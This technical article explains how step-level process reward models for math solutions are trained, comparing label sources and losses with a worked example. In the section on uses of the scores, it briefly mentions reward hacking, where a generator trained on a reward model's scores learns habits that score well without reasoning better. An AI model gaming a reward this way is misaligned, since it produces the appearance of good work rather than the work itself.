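# Training losses for step-level process reward classifiers

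## What a step classifier is trained to predict

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a worked solution, usually one a language model wrote for a mathematics problem. An outcome reward model gives the whole solution one score and learns only from whether the final answer is right. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) compared the two on MATH, a collection of competition problems. The PRM chose one solution from 1,860 attempts at each problem, and its choice had the right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems, well ahead of the outcome model.

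To train a PRM, developers collect solutions with labeled steps and adjust the model until its scores fit the labels. The loss is the formula that measures how far the scores are from the labels, and it usually takes only a line or two of algebra. The meaning of the labels is harder to interpret, because researchers use the name PRM for models trained on two quite different kinds of label.

### From a solution to a row of scores

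The input is a problem $x$ and an ordered list of steps $s_1, \dots, s_T$, which together make up a trajectory. The problem plus the steps up to step $t$ form a prefix. For each prefix the PRM computes an unbounded number, the logit $z_t$, and the sigmoid function turns it into a score between 0 and 1:

$$r_t = \sigma(z_t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}$$

Developers normally start from a pretrained language model. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) replaced the layer that predicts the next word with two linear layers and read the score at the last token (word fragment) of each step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) inserted a special marker after every step and read the score there. Its output layer gave two logits, one for "correct" and one for "incorrect". A softmax over two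 logits equals a sigmoid of their difference, so using two logits instead of one makes no substantive difference. Lightman and colleagues kept the ordinary language-model set-up and trained the model to predict a label token after each step.

These models process text from left to right, so the score at step 3 cannot depend on step 4. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) points out that this suits a PRM that has to judge unfinished solutions. It also means that the "score of step 3" is a score for the problem and steps 1 to 3 together.

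### Uses of the scores

The most common use of a PRM is best-of-N. A language model samples N solutions to a problem, the PRM scores them all, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. An aggregation rule turns each solution's step scores into one number by taking their minimum, their product, or the score of the last step. Lightman and colleagues used the product, which they interpreted as the probability that every step is correct. The minimum did almost as well, at 77.6%.

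Guided search uses the PRM earlier, during generation. In beam search, for example, the generator proposes several next steps, the search program keeps the prefixes with the best scores, and generation continues only from those. In reinforcement learning, the scores serve as rewards for training the generator. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) rewarded Mistral-7B after every step and raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 77.9% to 84.1%. Rewarding only whole solutions, with an outcome model, raised it to 81.8%. This use of a PRM risks reward hacking, where the generator learns habits that score well without reasoning any better. Finally, a PRM can locate errors: the user takes the first step that scores below some threshold as the place where the solution went wrong. The threshold is usually 0.5, according to *Efficient Process Reward Model Training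 via Active Learning* (2025).

These uses depend on different properties of the scores. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change which solution best-of-N picks under the minimum or last-step rule, but it may well change which step is the first to score below 0.5.

### Where the labels come from

Human annotators produced the first large set of step labels, PRM800K. Lightman and colleagues had them mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, and the filtered dataset has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. In the main phase, annotators stopped at the first negative step. The labels are good but expensive, and the annotators have to know the mathematics.

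Wang and colleagues replaced the annotators with rollouts. A rollout is a continuation that a language model samples from a prefix through to a final answer. Start K rollouts from the same prefix, compare each final answer with the known one, and the share that match is the Monte Carlo estimate:

$$\hat{p}_t = \frac{\text{rollouts from prefix } t \text{ that reach the right answer}}{K}$$

The fraction of rollouts that reach the right answer from a prefix, $\hat{p}_t$, estimates the success probability $p_t$, the chance that the model generating the rollouts gets the problem right from that prefix. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu et al., 2024) gives the example of two right answers in three rollouts, for an estimate of 0.67. The soft label is $\hat{p}_t$ itself. The hard label is 1 if at least one rollout succeeded and 0 if none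 did.

A language model can also act as a judge when prompted to check a solution step by step. Zhang and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on 860,000 solutions for which they also had rollout labels. They kept only the solutions where the judge and the rollouts agreed on the location of the first error, about 40% of the total. On the rest, the two methods disagreed about where the first error was or whether there was one.

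### A running example

Suppose a small language model is given this problem: "Pens cost 3 dollars and notebooks cost 5. Ana buys 14 items for 54 dollars. How many notebooks did she buy?" The answer is 6. The model writes the six steps below, and K = 8 rollouts start after each step.

| Step | Text | Correct? | Successes out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Let n be the number of notebooks, so there are 14 − n pens. | yes | 5 | 0.625 | 1 |
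| 2 | The total cost gives 5n + 3(14 − n) = 54. | yes | 6 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | Expanding, 5n + 42 − 3n = 54. | yes | 7 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 4 | So 2n = 54 + 42 = 96. | no | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 5 | Dividing by 2, n = 48. | follows from the error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | Ana bought 48 notebooks. | follows from the error | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first error is in step 4, which adds 42 instead of subtracting it. Seven of the eight rollouts from that step never corrected the error. The other reached 48 notebooks, compared that with the 14 items in the problem, then went back and subtracted 42 instead. Step 4 gets a hard label of 1 because one corrected rollout is enough.

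A label that calls an incorrect step correct is a false-positive label. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) singles out positive labels that rest on very few successes and finds that steps with these labels behave like negative steps with the label flipped.

Hard labels depend heavily on chance. If the true success probability after step 4 is 1/8, a fresh set of eight rollouts contains at least one success with probability $1-(1-\tfrac18)^8 \approx 0.66$, so step 4 would be labelled 0 about one time in three. More rollouts don't fix this, because with 64 of them at least one success is almost certain and step 4 nearly always gets the wrong label of 1. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern. The accuracy of their hard labels peaked at four rollouts and then fell, while their soft labels kept moving closer to the human ones. Soft labels also have sampling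 error, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p_t(1-p_t)/K}$, which can reach 0.18 when K is 8.

Steps 5 and 6 raise another difficulty. Step 5 correctly divides 96 by 2 to get 48, but its premise is false. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the correctness of such steps ambiguous. Annotators who stop at the first error avoid the issue, because they would label the first four steps of this solution 1, 1, 1, 0 and leave the rest unlabelled. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) avoids it by labelling prefixes, so that once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix also counts as incorrect.

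Labelling every step after the first 0 as 0 too creates pseudo-negatives, which are steps labelled incorrect only because they follow the first step labelled incorrect. In the human labels the first 0 is at step 4, so steps 5 and 6 would both be pseudo-negatives. In the rollout labels it is at step 5, so only step 6 would be. Zhang and colleagues drop every step after the first 0, so with the rollout labels they would train on steps 1 to 5 of this solution.

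### Correct, or likely to succeed?

Human annotators judge whether a step is correct, whereas rollouts measure how often a given model reaches the right answer from that step. Zhang and colleagues reserve the name PRM for models that judge the step and call a model that predicts eventual success a value model. This usage is not standard, and Gadetsky and colleagues note that some authors define a PRM as a value function. Wang and colleagues did so deliberately, defining a good step by its potential to lead to the right answer. Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, likewise want their model to rank success probabilities, expressed on the logit scale.

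Whether a step is correct and how likely it is to lead to the right answer can disagree in either direction. Suppose a problem asks whether 17 × 6 is even, and a step states that 17 × 6 = 104. The step is wrong, because the product is 102. But 104 is also even, so nearly every rollout will reach the right answer without correcting the error, and the success probability will be close to 1.

Conversely, a correct step can get a hard label of 0. Lightman and colleagues show a solution to the problem of simplifying tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which their generator solved in 0.1% of attempts. The solution begins by observing that 100° is not a special angle, which is true but barely helps solve the problem. If rollouts from this step succeed as rarely as attempts from scratch, all eight will fail about 99% of the time, and the step will be labeled 0.

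The measured accuracy of hard labels varies considerably between studies and datasets. Wang and colleagues checked 160 steps from GSM8K by hand and found that hard labels from four rollouts were right 86% of the time. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels from eight rollouts with the human labels of PRM800K and found between 61% and 67% agreement, depending on the model that produced the rollouts. The harder problems probably account for part of the gap. Using a bigger model did not help, as rollouts from a general model with 32 billion parameters gave 63% and those from a mathematics model with 1.5 billion gave 66%. Xie and colleagues attribute the false-positive labels to self-correction, which would explain why a more capable model need not produce better labels.

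They also argue that a step's correctness depends on the reasoning and should not change with the model that continues it. That seems right, but success probability can still be the more useful thing to predict. Someone running a beam search with one fixed generator wants to know which prefixes that generator can finish, so a correct step is of little use if the generator can't reach the answer from it. Someone checking a proof wants to know whether the step is correct, regardless of whether a generator could finish from there.

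The choice of target also affects which aggregation rule to use. Multiplying the scores makes sense if each one is the chance that one more step is correct, but not if each is the chance of reaching a correct final answer, since that chance already accounts for the remaining steps. In the running example, the estimate after step 3 is 0.875, while the product of the first three estimates is 0.41, which has no meaning as a probability. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score worked best for PRMs with rollout labels, and that the product or minimum worked better with human or judge labels.

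### Measures of a trained PRM

Best-of-N accuracy is the share of problems for which the solution with the highest PRM score has the right final answer. It is only meaningful when compared with the accuracy of majority voting, which picks the most common answer and needs no PRM, and with the upper limit for any selection method. That limit is the share of problems where at least one of the N solutions is right. In the main tests by Zhang and colleagues, which used N = 8 and seven benchmarks, majority voting averaged 66.2% and the upper limit averaged 74.7%, so a perfect PRM could have gained at most 8.5 points over voting.

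Best-of-N accuracy is based only on final answers, so it doesn't measure whether the steps are correct. Zheng and colleagues had experts review solutions with correct final answers, and the experts found errors in 3.5% of those from GSM8K, 18.8% from MATH and 51.8% from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level set. A PRM should give these flawed solutions low scores, but doing so may reduce its best-of-N accuracy.

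Their benchmark, ProcessBench, tests the steps directly. It has 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the first error or found none, and the PRM must name that step or report that there is no error. With $a_e$ as the accuracy on solutions that contain an error and $a_c$ as the accuracy on those that do not, the score is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_e\,a_c}{a_e + a_c}$$

A PRM that never predicts an error is right on every correct solution ($a_c = 1$) and wrong on every solution that contains an error ($a_e = 0$), so its score, the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, is zero. A PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K reached $a_e = 53.1\%$ and $a_c = 95.3\%$ on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, which gives a score of 68.2.

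ProcessBench requires the exact location of the first error. On the running example, a PRM that reproduced the hard labels perfectly would first drop below 0.5 at step 5, which is too late. One that reproduced the soft labels would drop below 0.5 at step 4, the correct location. But on a harder problem, where solutions continued from a correct first step succeed only a quarter of the time, the soft-label PRM would wrongly flag step 1.

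The threshold matters. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still uses 0.5. For two PRMs that output plain scalar scores, however, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on the GSM8K part.

The false-positive rate is the share of incorrect steps that the trained PRM scores as correct. It measures the classifier's mistakes, whereas a false-positive label is a mistake in the training data. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) treats accepting an incorrect step as more harmful than rejecting a correct one, because it can send the search down a bad branch, while rejecting a correct step leads to extra search.

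For best-of-N the argument is easiest to see with a PRM that simply accepts or rejects whole solutions. Let a share $\pi$ of the samples be right, and let the PRM accept a share $T$ of the right ones and $F$ of the wrong ones. Among accepted solutions, the share that is right is

$$\frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi) F}$$

If $F$ is zero, every solution the PRM accepts is correct, however many good solutions it rejects, and drawing more samples makes up for those rejections. With $\pi = 0.5$, $T = 0.9$ and $F = 0.2$, an accepted solution has an 82% chance of being correct, whether $N$ is 8 or 8,000.

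A PRM's published false-positive rate depends on the threshold, as F1 does, and on whether steps after the first error count as incorrect. Those later steps are often the easiest to reject, so including them can make the published rate lower than the PRM's rate on first errors alone.

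## Binary cross-entropy on hard labels

The most common way to train a PRM is to treat each step as a yes-or-no classification and apply binary cross-entropy. Two datasets from 2023 established the practice. With PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues trained the model to maximise the log-likelihood of the annotator's label after each step. *Math-Shepherd* used the same loss but took its labels from rollouts. Wang and colleagues chose hard labels for convenience, because two special tokens meaning "has potential" and "no potential" let them train the PRM with ordinary language-model software.

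### From rollout counts to a loss

In the pens and notebooks example, the hard labels are 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. The developer has to decide what to do with steps after the first 0. Zhang and colleagues would drop step 6, but according to Li and Li, existing datasets typically keep such steps as pseudo-negatives. Lightman and colleagues stopped at the first incorrect step partly to keep annotation cheap. Stopping there also made their comparison with outcome models cleaner, because the step labels of a wrong solution then add only the location of the first mistake to the outcome label.

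With $y_t$ as the hard label and $r_t$ as the sigmoid of the logit $z_t$, the loss for step $t$ is

$$\ell_t = -\big[\,y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)\,\big]$$

The loss for the solution is the average of $\ell_t$ over its labelled steps. Training depends on the gradient in the logit. The derivative of the loss in $r_t$ is $(r_t-y_t)/\big(r_t(1-r_t)\big)$, the derivative of the sigmoid is $r_t(1-r_t)$, and the product is simply prediction minus label:

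$$\frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial z_t} = r_t - y_t$$

Suppose a partly trained PRM gives the six steps the logits 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, −2, −3 and −3.

| Step | Logit | Score | Hard label | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.622 | 1 | 0.474 | −0.378 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.731 | 1 | 0.313 | −0.269 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.818 | 1 | 0.201 | −0.182 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.119 | 1 | 2.127 | −0.881 |
| 5 | −3 | 0.047 | 0 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
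| 6 | −3 | 0.047 | 0 (pseudo-negative) | 0.049 | 0.047 |

The average loss is 0.633 over steps 1 to 5 and 0.535 over steps 1 to 6. The gradient that is largest in magnitude is on step 4, the only step that contains the mistake. It is negative, so training raises that step's logit. The PRM had correctly given the step a low score, but its false-positive label accounts for two thirds of the total loss. With human labels, the loss on step 4 would be 0.127 and its gradient +0.119, and the average loss over the four labelled steps would be 0.279.

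A PRM that predicts a label token has a slightly different loss, because its softmax covers the whole vocabulary. Write $P_+$ and $P_-$ for the probabilities of the two label tokens. Then

$$-\log P_+ = -\log\frac{P_+}{P_++P_-} - \log(P_++P_-)$$

The fraction gives the binary cross-entropy. The remaining term goes to zero once the model puts all its probability on the two labels, which it should learn to do quickly. Lightman and colleagues used a neutral label for steps that were valid but ambiguous or unhelpful. Counting these steps as negative instead of positive lowered best-of-1,860 accuracy under the product rule by only 0.8 points. Wang and colleagues also found little difference between using two classes and three.

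### The target behind the any-success rule

Take a group of prefixes that the PRM cannot tell apart, and let a share $m$ of them have label 1. The average gradient over the group is $r - m$, which is zero when $r = m$. Binary cross-entropy therefore fits the expected label, and for rollout labels that expectation is easy to work out. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability $q$, all K fail with probability $(1-q)^K$, so the PRM's target is

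$$r^* = 1-(1-q)^K$$

| Success probability $q$ | K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.999 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.996 | 1.00 |

With eight rollouts, a step from which the model succeeds one time in ten gets the label "correct" 57% of the time. The target crosses 0.5 when the chance of success per rollout is $q = 1-2^{-1/K}$, which is 0.083 for K = 8 and 0.011 for K = 64. For a PRM trained with eight rollouts, the usual threshold of 0.5 therefore separates steps with at least an 8% chance of success from the rest, so it can accept incorrect steps that rollouts sometimes repair. Requiring more than one success for the label "correct" would raise the crossing point.

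The rule also makes it hard to distinguish steps with fair prospects from steps with good ones. A step with $q = 0.5$ gets a label of 0 once in 256 times, and a step with $q = 0.9$ once in 100 million. The expected label still rises with $q$, so an ideally trained PRM would rank the two steps correctly, but a real training set contains almost no evidence of that ranking. This matters for best-of-N, where the PRM often has to choose among solutions that all look reasonable.

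If $q$ is always 0 or 1, the label is exact for any K. Li and Li similarly prove that if a correct step almost always leads to another correct step, and an incorrect step to another incorrect one, success probabilities approach 1 and 0 respectively, and classification estimates them without bias. They use this result to present classification as a special case of their ranking loss.

Dropping the steps after the first 0 doesn't alter the target. It changes how often a prefix appears in the training data, but each prefix that remains has its own fresh rollouts. Pseudo-negatives do alter it, because a step then gets a 1 only if every step before it did too:

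$$r^*_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t}\big[1-(1-q_s)^K\big]$$

Suppose three correct steps on a hard problem have $q = 0.25$ each, and a fourth correct step has $q = 0.9$. Judged on its own rollouts, the fourth step is almost always labeled 1. With pseudo-negatives, it is labeled 1 only 73% of the time, because all eight rollouts from any of the three earlier steps may have failed.

### Averaging and long solutions

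Li and Li average the loss within each solution, whereas *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* averages it over the labelled steps of all solutions together. This changes how much weight each step gets. If one solution has 4 labelled steps and another has 20, averaging within solutions gives each solution half the weight, so a step in the short one counts five times as much as a step in the long one. Pooling weights every step equally, which gives the long solution 83% of the total weight.

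Averaging within solutions has a less obvious effect when the labels stop at the first error. Imagine 1,000 solutions whose second steps look alike to the PRM. In 900 of them the step is correct, and each of those solutions goes on to have ten labelled steps. In the other 100 the step is wrong and the labels end there, at two. Each correct step now has weight 1/10 and each wrong one 1/2, so the best-fitting score is

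$$\frac{900/10}{900/10+100/2} = 0.64$$

although 90% of the steps are correct. The PRM can't compensate, because at step 2 it has not read how long the solution will be. Pooling gives 0.9. For anyone who wants scores that work as probabilities, pooling is the safer choice with labels of this kind. It is also easy to lose by accident: if each processor handles one solution at a time and the software averages the processors' losses, the result is an average within solutions again.

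A sound loss doesn't guarantee calibrated scores. Lightman and colleagues found that their largest PRM was slightly biased towards positive labels, so when they used it to label data for smaller models, they counted a step as incorrect if the PRM gave a negative label more than 20% probability.

### The position of the first error

A common criticism of binary cross-entropy is that it treats the steps of a solution as independent. Li and Li use this criticism to motivate their ranking loss, and *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* objects that binary cross-entropy imposes no relation between the scores of successive prefixes.

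Whether the complaint holds depends on the labels. Let $j$ be the position of the first error, and read $r_t$ as the probability that step $t$ is correct given that all earlier steps are. The first error is at step $j$ if steps 1 to $j-1$ are correct and step $j$ is not, so by the chain rule of probability

$$P(j) = (1-r_j)\prod_{t<j} r_t, \qquad -\log P(j) = -\log(1-r_j)-\sum_{t<j}\log r_t$$

The right-hand expression is binary cross-entropy summed over the steps through the first error, with labels 1, …, 1, 0. For a solution without errors, the probability is the product of all the $r_t$, and the loss is cross-entropy with every label equal to 1. Gadetsky and colleagues write the standard objective for supervised PRMs in this form, as the likelihood of the first error's position.

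On the running example, with the logits above and the human labels, the probabilities of a first error at steps 1 to 6 are 0.378, 0.167, 0.083, 0.328, 0.042 and 0.002, and the probability of no error is about 0.0001. The true position, step 4, has probability 0.328, and $-\log 0.328 = 1.116$ equals the sum of the four step losses. Step 1 is the most probable position because its score of 0.62 leaves a 38% chance of an error there. The threshold rule does not account for that chance and picks step 4, the first step to score below 0.5.

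If the labels stop at the first error, the loss does not assume that steps are independent. Each score is conditional on the text before it, and language models are trained on whole sentences by summing the logs of such conditional probabilities. The objection about independence is stronger with pseudo-negatives. Those labels can change from 1 to 0 but never back, and a sum over all six steps does not account for this constraint. If we treat that sum as the log-likelihood of a label sequence, the six scores above assign 55% of the probability to sequences that cannot occur, such as 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0.

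Li and Li illustrate the problem with a solution to $x=\sqrt{11-2x}+4$ that makes a sign error in step 4. Their cross-entropy PRM scored the seven steps 0.92, 0.88, 0.85, 0.63, 0.58, 0.49 and 0.40, so a threshold of 0.5 would place the error at step 6. This is one chosen example, and the PRM was trained on Math-Shepherd's labels. A labelling rule that marks steps correct too readily could produce the same slow decline under any loss that fits those labels closely.

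### Solutions with only an outcome label

A more practical limitation is that the loss needs step labels, while outcome labels take almost no extra work to get when the final answer can be checked. The simplest remedy is to copy the outcome label onto every step. The rest of the solution after any prefix is a single rollout, so the copied label is a hard label with K = 1. If the solutions haven't been filtered, its expected value is the generator's success probability from that prefix. These copies are very noisy as step labels. *FreePRM* (2025) also derives its step labels from the outcome, but it adds a third "buffer" probability alongside "right" and "wrong", which can account for steps whose correctness the outcome doesn't determine.

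It is also possible to leave the position of the error open. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* treats the task as multiple-instance learning, in which a label applies to a group and indicates only whether at least one member is positive, here a prefix with an error. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, reach a similar loss through probability, under the name conditional reward modelling. Their model predicts $h_t$, the chance that step $t$ is the first to go wrong, which is $1-r_t$ in the notation above. The chance that the whole solution is sound is then

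$$S = \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t)$$

For a solution with a right answer the loss is $-\log S$, which is cross-entropy with every label set to 1. For a wrong answer with a known error position they use $-\log P(j)$, the cross-entropy up to the first error. The new term is $-\log(1-S)$, which applies to every wrong answer. Since $1-S$ is the sum of $P(j)$ over all positions, this term needs no knowledge of where the error is. Its gradient in the logit of $r_t$ is

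$$\frac{S}{1-S}\,(1-r_t)$$

Training lowers every logit, and it lowers that of the lowest-scoring step most. With three steps scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, the gradients are 0.09, 0.09 and 0.38. This reinforces the PRM's existing estimate of where the error is, which helps only if that estimate is roughly right. When the error's position is known, adding this term is, strictly speaking, double counting, because an error at step $j$ already implies a wrong answer.

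In an ablation that kept all the outcome labels, Zhang, Shan and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the share of wrong solutions that had a first-error label. Best-of-128 accuracy on MATH500, the 500 held-out MATH problems, was 38.2% with no first-error labels, 47.6% when a tenth of the wrong solutions had them, 55.0% when half did and 56.6% when all did. With no first-error labels, accuracy fell as the number of sampled solutions grew, from 47.0% with 8 to 38.2% with 128.

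Conditional reward modelling's gains over ordinary cross-entropy in best-of-N were small and uneven. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the PRM, it scored 53.0% against 54.2% on MATH500 at N = 8, and 56.6% against 54.6% at N = 128. The gain was clearer in beam search with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model and 100 samples, from 60.1% to 64.1%. The difference was largest in reinforcement learning without answer checking, where accuracy on MATH500 was 77.8% against 71.6%. The generator trained on the ordinary PRM's scores had drifted into long, repetitive text. Zhang, Shan and colleagues say conditional reward modelling avoided this because it links step rewards to the outcome. The form of the reward may also have helped. The reward for each step is $\log(1-h_t)$, which is never positive, so extra steps cannot raise a solution's total. A developer could use $\log r_t$ from an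 ordinary PRM in the same way.

Conditional reward modelling assumes that a solution, once wrong, stays wrong. Suppose Ana's solution had a seventh step: "48 is more than 14 items, so subtract 42 instead, which gives 2n = 12 and n = 6." The answer would then be right, so the loss $-\log S$ would raise the score of every step, including the mistaken step 4.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, from September 2026, allows for such corrections. Each prefix is either valid or contains an unresolved error. For each step the model predicts a break probability $\alpha_t$, that the step turns a valid prefix into an invalid one, and a repair probability $\beta_t$, that it does the reverse. The probability $g_t$ of a valid prefix starts at 1 and follows

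$$g_t = g_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-g_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

If $g_6$ is 0.05 and the seventh step has $\alpha_7 = 0.1$ and $\beta_7 = 0.8$, then $g_7$ is about 0.81. The loss is again binary cross-entropy. It applies to $g_t$ at every step that has a label, and to the final $g_T$ for solutions that have only an outcome label. If every $\beta_t$ is zero, $g_t$ becomes the running product used in conditional reward modelling.

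The experiments used a fifth of PRM800K for step labels and a larger set of solutions with outcome labels. All the PRMs in the table started from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The best-of-N column averages MATH500 results over six generators and five values of N. The beam search column also shows MATH500 results, and the last column averages results on six benchmarks after reinforcement learning.

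| Training loss | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-N | Beam search | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on step labels | 56.6 | 69.1 | 59.8 | 59.0 |
| Cross-entropy, outcome copied to every step | 37.6 | 73.9 | 75.2 | 62.9 |
| Cross-entropy on step labels, plus outcome at the last step | 61.5 | 73.6 | 75.4 | 63.1 |
| Conditional reward modelling with both kinds of label | 46.3 | 73.4 | 68.2 | 61.1 |
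| Reasoning state propagation with both kinds of label | 65.8 | 74.4 | 78.6 | 65.4 |

Reasoning state propagation scores best in every column, but the simplest way to combine the labels, adding one cross-entropy term at the last step, achieves most of the gain in best-of-N accuracy. It raises accuracy by 4.5 points over step labels alone, and propagation adds another 0.8. Propagation has a larger advantage in finding errors and in beam search. In reinforcement learning, training on final answers alone reached 63.0, so only propagation clearly improved on having no PRM. The PRM trained on copied outcomes was the worst at locating errors but still selected solutions well, as one would expect of a model that predicts whether a solution will succeed rather than whether each step is correct.

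The 69.1 probably understates what plain cross-entropy can do, because best-of-N used the last step's score for every PRM, a rule that Zhang and colleagues (the Qwen team) had found a poor match for human step labels. The results also reflect outcome labels that were better than a bare answer check would give, because their creators had filtered the solutions with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

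It is less clear that propagation works by carrying information from one step to the next. The influence of one prefix's state on the next is $1-\alpha_t-\beta_t$, and its median in the trained model was only 0.09. Two typical steps would shrink the influence to under 1%, which leaves $g_t$ close to a separate prediction for each prefix. However, stopping the outcome loss from reaching earlier steps cut average beam-search accuracy by 6.7 points and ProcessBench F1 by 4.0, so the small influence that remains between steps seems to matter. Repair contributes little to finding errors, since F1 was still 64.5 with $\beta_t$ fixed at zero. Conditional reward modelling reached only 46.3, so most of the gap between the two methods must come from other differences, such as how they apply the step labels. Conditional reward modelling applies cross-entropy to each step's own factor $1-h_t$, while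 propagation applies it to the running probability $g_t$, which is also the value it compares with the 0.5 threshold.

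## Cross-entropy, squared error and count likelihoods on success probabilities

A hard label discards most of the information from the rollouts. In the pens and notebooks example, steps 3 and 4 both get the hard label 1, although their soft labels are 0.875 and 0.125. *MM-PRM* (2025), which describes a PRM for mathematics problems with images, uses soft labels because they also reflect the problem's difficulty and the generator's uncertainty.

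Two losses are common for a score $r$ and a soft label $\hat p$:

$$\ell_{\text{CE}} = -\big[\hat p\log r + (1-\hat p)\log(1-r)\big], \qquad \ell_{\text{SE}} = (r-\hat p)^2$$

The first loss is the binary cross-entropy from the previous section, which Xie and colleagues write as a single formula for both hard and soft labels. The second is squared error.

### The minimum of each loss

Let $q$ be the true success probability. Averaged over many sets of K rollouts, $\hat p$ equals $q$. Cross-entropy is linear in $\hat p$, so its expected value simply has $q$ in place of $\hat p$. Squared error splits into two parts:

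$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell_{\text{CE}} = -\big[q\log r+(1-q)\log(1-r)\big], \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\ell_{\text{SE}} = (r-q)^2+\frac{q(1-q)}{K}$$

The derivative of the first expression with respect to $r$ is $(r-q)/\big(r(1-r)\big)$, which is zero only at $r=q$. The second is also smallest at $r=q$, because its last term doesn't depend on $r$. The target for both losses is therefore the success probability, whether K is 1 or 64. With hard labels, the target was $1-(1-q)^K$, which changes with K.

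Neither loss falls to zero, even when the scores are perfect. For a step with $q=0.5$, the expected cross-entropy is at least 0.69, so a training curve that levels off well above zero does not by itself indicate failure.

If the PRM can't distinguish some prefixes, the score that minimizes both cross-entropy and squared error is the average of their success probabilities. When half of them have $q=0.2$ and half have $q=0.9$, the best score for all is 0.55. This result is exact for both losses, since cross-entropy is linear in the label, although *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) states in a footnote that it is exact for squared error but only approximate for cross-entropy.

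The losses differ in how heavily they penalize an error. Scoring 0.55 when $q$ is 0.50 and scoring 0.06 when $q$ is 0.01 both raise the expected squared error by 0.0025. The expected cross-entropy rises by 0.005 in the first case and 0.033 in the second. When a PRM can't fit every step, training with cross-entropy will therefore prioritize steps with $q$ near 0 or 1 more than training with squared error would.

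### Gradients and confident mistakes

The derivative of squared error in $r$ is $2(r-\hat p)$, and the sigmoid contributes a factor of $r(1-r)$. In cross-entropy that factor cancels, as it did for hard labels. The gradients in the logit $z$ are

$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{CE}}}{\partial z}=r-\hat p, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{SE}}}{\partial z}=2(r-\hat p)\,r(1-r)$$

For the partly trained PRM from the previous section, replacing step 4's hard label with its soft label shrinks the cross-entropy gradient on that step from −0.881 to −0.006.

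Now suppose that the PRM wrongly scores step 4 as almost certain to succeed.

| Score for step 4 | Cross-entropy gradient | Squared-error gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.188 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 0.575 | 0.242 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.775 | 0.140 | 5.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.865 | 0.017 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 0.874 | 0.0017 | 500 |

Beyond a certain level of confidence, the more confident a wrong prediction is, the less squared error corrects it. A higher learning rate doesn't solve this, because it enlarges the updates from all the other steps too. For plain gradient descent on a single logit with a label of 0, moving the score from 0.99 to 0.5 takes about ten times as many updates with squared error as with cross-entropy.

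This matters less often for a new output layer, whose scores usually start near 0.5, where squared error works well enough. The risk is greater when a developer fine-tunes an existing PRM or reads the score from a language model's "yes" and "no" tokens, since the model may already be confidently wrong.

The weakness comes from the sigmoid, which some PRMs omit. They apply squared error directly to an unbounded output, so the gradient is $2(z-\hat p)$ and grows with the error. But scores can then fall outside 0 to 1, and under the product rule, two negative step scores would multiply to a positive score.

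*Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared this kind of regression with cross-entropy on a label token. Regression gave lower best-of-N accuracy on both GSM8K and MATH, and the gap on MATH was large. The comparison doesn't isolate the loss, because the regression version also split each solution into separate training examples, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues suspect that this made learning harder.

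A comparison in *SCOPE* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) has a similar problem, because it pairs squared error with soft labels and cross-entropy with hard ones. Xu and colleagues chose squared error on the grounds that it handles continuous values better. The derivation above does not support this, since cross-entropy has the same minimum and a stronger gradient. Their printed squared-error formula also has a stray minus sign, so minimising it as written would reward larger errors.

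### Sampling error and the number of rollouts

The Monte Carlo estimate has variance $q(1-q)/K$. For $K=8$ and $q=0.5$, the variance is 0.031 and the standard deviation is 0.18, as mentioned earlier. About 29% of prefixes with this $q$ get a label that is off by at least 0.25. For $q=0.9$, the variance is 0.011 and the standard deviation is 0.11. The label is then 1 in 43% of cases and 0.875 in another 38%. Halving the standard deviation would take 32 rollouts. Zhang and colleagues, the Qwen team, call estimates from eight rollouts crude.

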